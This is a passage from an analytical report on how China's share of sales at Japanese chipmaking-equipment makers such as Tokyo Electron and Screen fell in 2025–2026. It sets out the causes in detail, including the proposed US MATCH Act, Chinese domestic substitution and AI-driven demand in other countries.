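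Another objection is that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers. When Japan announced its first controls, Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at Toyo Securities, said China would eventually have to develop its own machines (Taipei Times, 2023). A Chinese fab that can buy a Japanese cleaning machine has little commercial reason to risk production on an unproven local one. If the fab can't buy the Japanese machine, the local maker gains a customer and experience in a working fab.

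The select committee replies that China's drive to replace foreign tools predates the export controls, and that Beijing may already be spending as much on its toolmakers as they can absorb. Some Chinese fabs have a direct interest in replacing foreign tools. The state investor that owns SwaySure and PST, two of Tokyo Electron's leading Chinese customers, also owns SiCarrier, a toolmaker that aims to replace foreign suppliers.

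The committee accepts that narrow controls can help Chinese toolmakers, because a fab can fill one gap with a local machine and keep importing the rest. It proposes banning so many machines at once that China would have to replace all of them while its fabs, the toolmakers' main customers, were shrinking. Such a ban might slow substitution for some years, but nobody has tried one, and it would depend on Japan, the Netherlands and the United States all keeping to it. The risk for Tokyo is that Japanese companies would give up their largest market immediately and still face stronger Chinese competitors later.

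### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would end the exemption for any ally that did not adopt comparable controls. Its House sponsor, the Republican Michael Baumgartner, pointed out that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest.

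Under the bill, as Hamamoto describes it, US officials would first identify "chokepoint" tools, which China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese facilities that make advanced chips. They would then press allied governments to control exports of those tools to all of China and to require licences for exports to those facilities and for servicing there. If an ally did not comply by a deadline, the Commerce Department would extend US controls to that country's tools. It could lift those controls once the ally adopted equivalent rules.

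The bill would also apply US rules to foreign chokepoint tools with any controlled American content. The usual threshold for goods going to most countries is 25 percent of the value. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote software updates, training and troubleshooting as well as repairs. That matters to Tokyo Electron because it sells parts and service for machines already in Chinese fabs. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

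The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The amendments removed a list of named Chinese companies, narrowed the range of tools and lengthened the allies' deadline from 150 to 240 days. The Senate version kept the 150-day deadline. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the attempt as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In July a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed, and the House passed its version without the MATCH Act.

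The effort revived in the autumn. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip-control bills to the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's was the last approval supporters needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The version under discussion gives allies 150 days. It would let companies service restricted tools in China with US permission, whereas an earlier draft would have banned servicing outright. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

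The Dutch government has openly opposed the MATCH Act. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He said the first priority was to get the act out of the defence bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that the EU's own controls had no leaks. Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese scholars in the same article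 accused Washington of pursuing its rivalry with China at its allies' expense.

Tokyo appears to have taken no public position on the MATCH Act, although Japanese companies may have more to lose than ASML. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, while several Japanese toolmakers earn over 30 percent of their revenue there, according to Hamamoto. Hamamoto expects the government to coordinate closely with Washington and present the result as Japan's own decision, as it did in 2023. The dispute over Taiwan may also make Tokyo reluctant to quarrel publicly with the United States, which it relies on for defence. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the 150-day deadline, Japan will have until about May 2027 to tighten its controls or win an exception.

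## How far the share fell in 2025 and 2026, and why

Tokyo Electron and Screen both told investors in 2024 that China's share of their sales would fall. It did, though later than Tokyo Electron expected, and Tokyo Electron's sales to China, measured in yen, fell much less than the share did.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In May 2024 Tokyo Electron expected China's share of its sales to be below 40 percent for the year to March 2025, but its quarterly figures work out to about 42 percent. In November 2024 it forecast 30 percent for the following year, according to Alpha Spread's *Strong AI Demand Drives Growth at Tokyo Electron*. Spending on advanced chips was rising, and new Chinese fabs were working on yield, the fraction of chips on a wafer that are usable, instead of adding capacity. Envalith, an investment research firm that attended the company's briefing, put the share for the year to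 March 2026 at 34.1 percent in its *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026).

About half of that four-point miss came from lower-than-planned sales outside China. In spring 2025 Tokyo Electron forecast total sales of ¥2,600 billion for the year to March 2026, but it sold only ¥2,443.5 billion. If it had met that forecast with the same sales to China, China's share would have been 32 percent.

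Kawai's forecast for the whole industry was also too low. On Tokyo Electron's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, for the year to March 2025, he estimated China's share of world WFE spending at about 45 percent in 2024 and forecast about 35 percent for 2025. A year later, the company put the 2025 share in the upper 30s. Screen came closest, forecasting 41 percent for the year to March 2025, when the result was 42 percent.

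### The path after the peak

The yen amounts are again shares multiplied by total sales, and the one for the year to March 2025 adds up four quarters.

| Company | Period | China share | China sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2025 | about 42% | about ¥1,015 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | January–March 2025 | 34.3% | about ¥225 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | April–June 2025 | 38.6% | about ¥212 billion |
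| Tokyo Electron | July–September 2025 | 40.3% | about ¥254 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | October–December 2025 | 31.8% | about ¥176 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | January–March 2026 | 27% | about ¥192 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2026 | 34.1% | about ¥833 billion |
| Screen | Year to March 2025 | 42% | – |
| Screen | April–June 2025 | 34% | – |
| Screen | April–September 2025 | 40% | – |

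China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales first dropped sharply in January–March 2025, by 8.4 percentage points. Kawamoto said it fell because some shipments had gone out a quarter early and investment by newer Chinese customers had peaked. In the next quarter, Tokyo Electron cut its sales forecast for the year to ¥2,350 billion because customers had become more cautious about investing. Chiang and Hsiao, in *Tokyo Electron revises profit outlook amid China sales slowdown and market shifts*, also cite slower sales in China.

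Chinese buying then picked up again. Tokyo Electron's China share was back at 40.3 percent in July–September 2025, and the company raised its full-year forecast by ¥30 billion, according to *Tokyo Electron raises full-year guidance after strong Q2 results* (2025). Screen's share was 34 percent in April–June but 40 percent for April–September, according to SCREEN Holdings' *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If sales were about equal in the two quarters, its July–September share must have been in the mid-40s. Kokusai Electric's revenue rose 33 percent in July–September, to ¥65.4 billion. The company beat its forecast partly because equipment sales to local Chinese chipmakers came sooner than expected, according to Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025).

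China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales had fallen again by January–March 2026, to 27 percent. The share fell because the company's total sales rose 29 percent from the previous quarter, while its sales to China rose only about 9 percent.

Between the peak quarter of April–June 2024 and January–March 2026, Tokyo Electron's sales to China fell by about 31 percent, from ¥277 billion to ¥192 billion. Its sales to all other countries rose by 87 percent, from ¥278 billion to ¥520 billion. Growth elsewhere accounts for a little under two thirds of the 23-point fall in China's share of the company's sales, and lower sales to China account for the rest.

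Tokyo Electron sold slightly more to China in the year to March 2026 than the ¥813 billion it sold there in the year to March 2024, at the height of the surge. Over those two years, its sales elsewhere recovered from ¥1,017 billion to about ¥1,610 billion, close to their level before the slump. This brought China's share of sales to 34.1 percent, near the 32.6 percent it would have reached in the year to March 2024 if sales elsewhere had held steady. China's share was 23.9 percent in the year to March 2023, so the company has kept much of the business it gained.

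### Autumn 2026

The latest results continue the shift towards other customers. On 30 October 2026 Tokyo Electron forecast an 87 percent rise in operating profit, to ¥1.17 trillion, driven by demand from the AI boom. Kawamoto told reporters there were "no signs that this is slowing down" (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026). Kokusai Electric's revenue rose 35.5 percent in July–September, to ¥88.6 billion, as AI-related investment lifted its sales of DRAM and logic tools (EconoTimes, *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales*, 2026). Screen has raised its sales forecast to ¥743 billion for the year ending March 2027 and expects strong demand for AI, memory and logic chips (Quartr, *SCREEN Holdings (7735) Q1 2027 earnings summary*).

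Growth like this can keep the China share low even if Chinese orders don't fall. In April, Tokyo Electron forecast sales of ¥1,570 billion for April–September 2026. If its China sales stayed at their quarterly average for the year to March 2026, about ¥208 billion, the share would be between 26 and 27 percent.

### Nikkei's count of five companies

In June 2026 Nikkei added up the China sales of Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric and two makers of back-end tools, Advantest (chip testers) and Disco (wafer-cutting machines). In the year to March 2026, the five companies' combined China sales fell for the first time, to ¥1.47 trillion, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026).

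TrendForce's article gives the fall as 10 percent in one place and 12 percent in another. The higher figure is probably right. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) also gives 12 percent. For all five companies, a 10 percent fall would be only ¥163 billion, and a 12 percent fall would be about ¥200 billion. Tokyo Electron's sales to China alone fell by about ¥182 billion. If the total had fallen by only 10 percent, the other four must have increased their combined sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with the losses at Screen and Kokusai Electric.

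Sales by the three front-end makers fell by nearly 20 percent, while Advantest's rose by about 20 percent and Disco's by nearly 10 percent. Chinese customers were spending less on the tools that had led the surge, but they were not leaving Japanese suppliers as a whole.

### Why front-end sales fell

Growth in other countries explains much of the fall in the share, but not why Tokyo Electron sold China 18 percent less in the year to March 2026 than the year before. SEMI's figures don't support spending cuts by Chinese fabs as the cause. China's total equipment market was $49.55 billion in 2024 and $49.31 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese technology site Xinzhixun in *国产化率四年翻倍* (2026), while Tokyo Electron's sales to China fell by about 17 percent between the same two calendar years.

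SEMI's total includes back-end tools, so growth in back-end spending could hide some decline in front-end spending. But back-end tools are a small part of the market, so even a 20 percent rise in spending on them would offset only a slight fall in front-end spending.

#### The end of early buying

If Chinese fabs had bought heavily in advance and then stopped, total Chinese spending on wafer fab equipment should have fallen in 2025. Kawai expected such a fall, and his percentages, applied to a world market of about $110 billion in both 2024 and 2025, imply a drop from about $50 billion to $39 billion. SEMI's total for China was flat, so either early buying was a smaller part of the surge than he thought, or other Chinese buyers took over as the first ones stopped.

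The second possibility fits Tokyo Electron's expectation that its newer Chinese customers would suspend investment. A toolmaker that had sold heavily to those companies would lose sales even in a flat market. This may have happened to Tokyo Electron, but the company does not publish sales by Chinese customer, so the size of the effect is unknown.

#### Domestic substitution

Nikkei attributes the fall to Chinese toolmakers taking the business. According to Xinzhixun, the research firm MIR estimates that Chinese-made machines made up the following shares of Chinese spending on each type of tool.

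| Type of tool | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All front-end tools | 10% | 21% |
| Etching | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning | 23% | 30% |
| All back-end tools | 19% | 36% |

These gains over four years are large but too gradual to explain all of Tokyo Electron's fall in one year. If Chinese front-end spending was flat in 2025 and foreign toolmakers as a group lost 17 percent of their sales, as Tokyo Electron did, the Chinese-made share would have had to jump from about 5 percent to 21 percent within the year. But MIR had already put that share at 10 percent in 2021. At the average pace since 2021, substitution would have reduced foreign suppliers' sales by only 3 or 4 percent.

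Substitution by Chinese-made tools is a much stronger explanation in etching, one of Tokyo Electron's main businesses. A 17 percent loss there would require the Chinese-made share to have risen from about 24 to 37 percent in 2025. That rise is roughly half of the four-year gain, which is fast but possible. In cleaning, Chinese makers gained only seven percentage points in four years, so substitution explains little of any fall in Screen's sales of cleaning machines.

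The back-end figures also complicate Nikkei's account. Chinese-made tools gained more market share in back-end tools than in front-end tools as a whole, yet Advantest and Disco sold more to China. Their Chinese customers were probably expanding fast enough to buy more from both Chinese and Japanese suppliers.

Tokyo Electron accepts that it is losing ground to Chinese toolmakers in simpler tools. Kawai told analysts that they were growing rapidly with government support and gaining share in commodity equipment, where it is hard to make one machine better than another. Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025) reports that he also said in June 2025 that the company was on course to widen its technical lead over them. But a lead in machines for AI chips does little to protect sales to Chinese fabs that make car chips.

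Beijing also now requires its chipmakers to buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, and that target may rise to about 70 percent for mature chips by 2027, according to the Japanese outlet Newswitch, which TrendForce cites. MIR's 21 percent is far below the requirement, partly because fabs also buy machines for existing lines. The China Semiconductor Industry Association puts the domestic share higher, at about 35 percent for mainstream equipment in early 2026, but below 25 percent for measurement and ion-implantation tools and close to zero for lithography.

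#### Export controls

In spring 2025, Kawai saw no significant change in the Chinese market from export rules. Some signs of an effect have appeared since then. Tokyo Electron's share of the world etching market fell by 0.9 percentage points over the year to March 2026, which Envalith attributes mainly to the mix of customers and to regulations that shifted delivery dates. Postponed deliveries may still be recorded as sales later.

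American toolmakers' sales to China rose in early 2026 even though they work under stricter export controls than Japanese toolmakers, which suggests that controls were not the main cause of the Japanese decline. Applied Materials' China revenue was about 20 percent higher in February–April 2026 than a year earlier, and KLA's rose from $796 million to about $820 million in January–March. China's equipment market grew by 7 percent in January–March, to $10.99 billion, while Tokyo Electron's sales there fell by about 14 percent from a year earlier.

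Lam Research, Tokyo Electron's rival in etching, got 35 percent of its revenue from China in July–September 2026, up from 26 percent in the previous quarter but down from 43 percent a year earlier (EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026)). The 35 percent came to $2.89 billion. If Lam's total revenue in July–September 2025 was no higher than its $5.84 billion in January–March 2026, the 43 percent was at most $2.5 billion, and Lam's sales to China grew over the year even though China's share of its revenue fell.

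Lam still says that American licensing rules have reduced its China revenue and may reduce it further, but other demand was large enough to outweigh the loss. Lam's results also make it hard to attribute Tokyo Electron's decline to Chinese substitutes alone, since Chinese etching machines compete with Lam's too. Some of Tokyo Electron's lost sales probably went to other foreign suppliers, or disappeared when its own customers stopped building. An analyst on the company's spring 2025 call suggested that Lam and Applied had become more aggressive in China, but Kawai replied that competition with American toolmakers had not changed.

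Controls may matter more by pushing Chinese fabs to try local machines. If so, they caused some of the substitution in MIR's figures.

#### AI spending elsewhere

Taiwan's equipment spending rose by 90 percent in 2025 and South Korea's by 26 percent, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year (4Q) Earnings Preview*. China's share of the world market fell from 42 percent to about 37 percent even though its spending was flat. The reverse happened in 2023, when a slump elsewhere made the growth in Chinese buying look bigger than it was.

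ASML's China share fell by eight percentage points, to 19 percent, in January–March 2026. Faster growth elsewhere, Dutch controls and the end of earlier Chinese buying are more likely reasons than Chinese competition, which TrendForce cites. Chinese fabs have almost no domestic lithography machines to buy instead, so local rivals can't have taken much of ASML's business.

Tokyo Electron has been counting on the same growth. Late in 2025, Kawamoto told Nikkei that tools for advanced chips would reach nearly 40 percent of the company's sales, enough to offset the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

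The company expects China's share of world WFE spending to slip to the mid-30s percent in 2026, but in a market of at least $150 billion. Chinese spending would therefore exceed $50 billion, probably more than in 2025. How much of this spending Japanese companies can win depends on how quickly Chinese etching and deposition tools improve, and on whether the MATCH Act or an equivalent Japanese rule closes part of the market to them.
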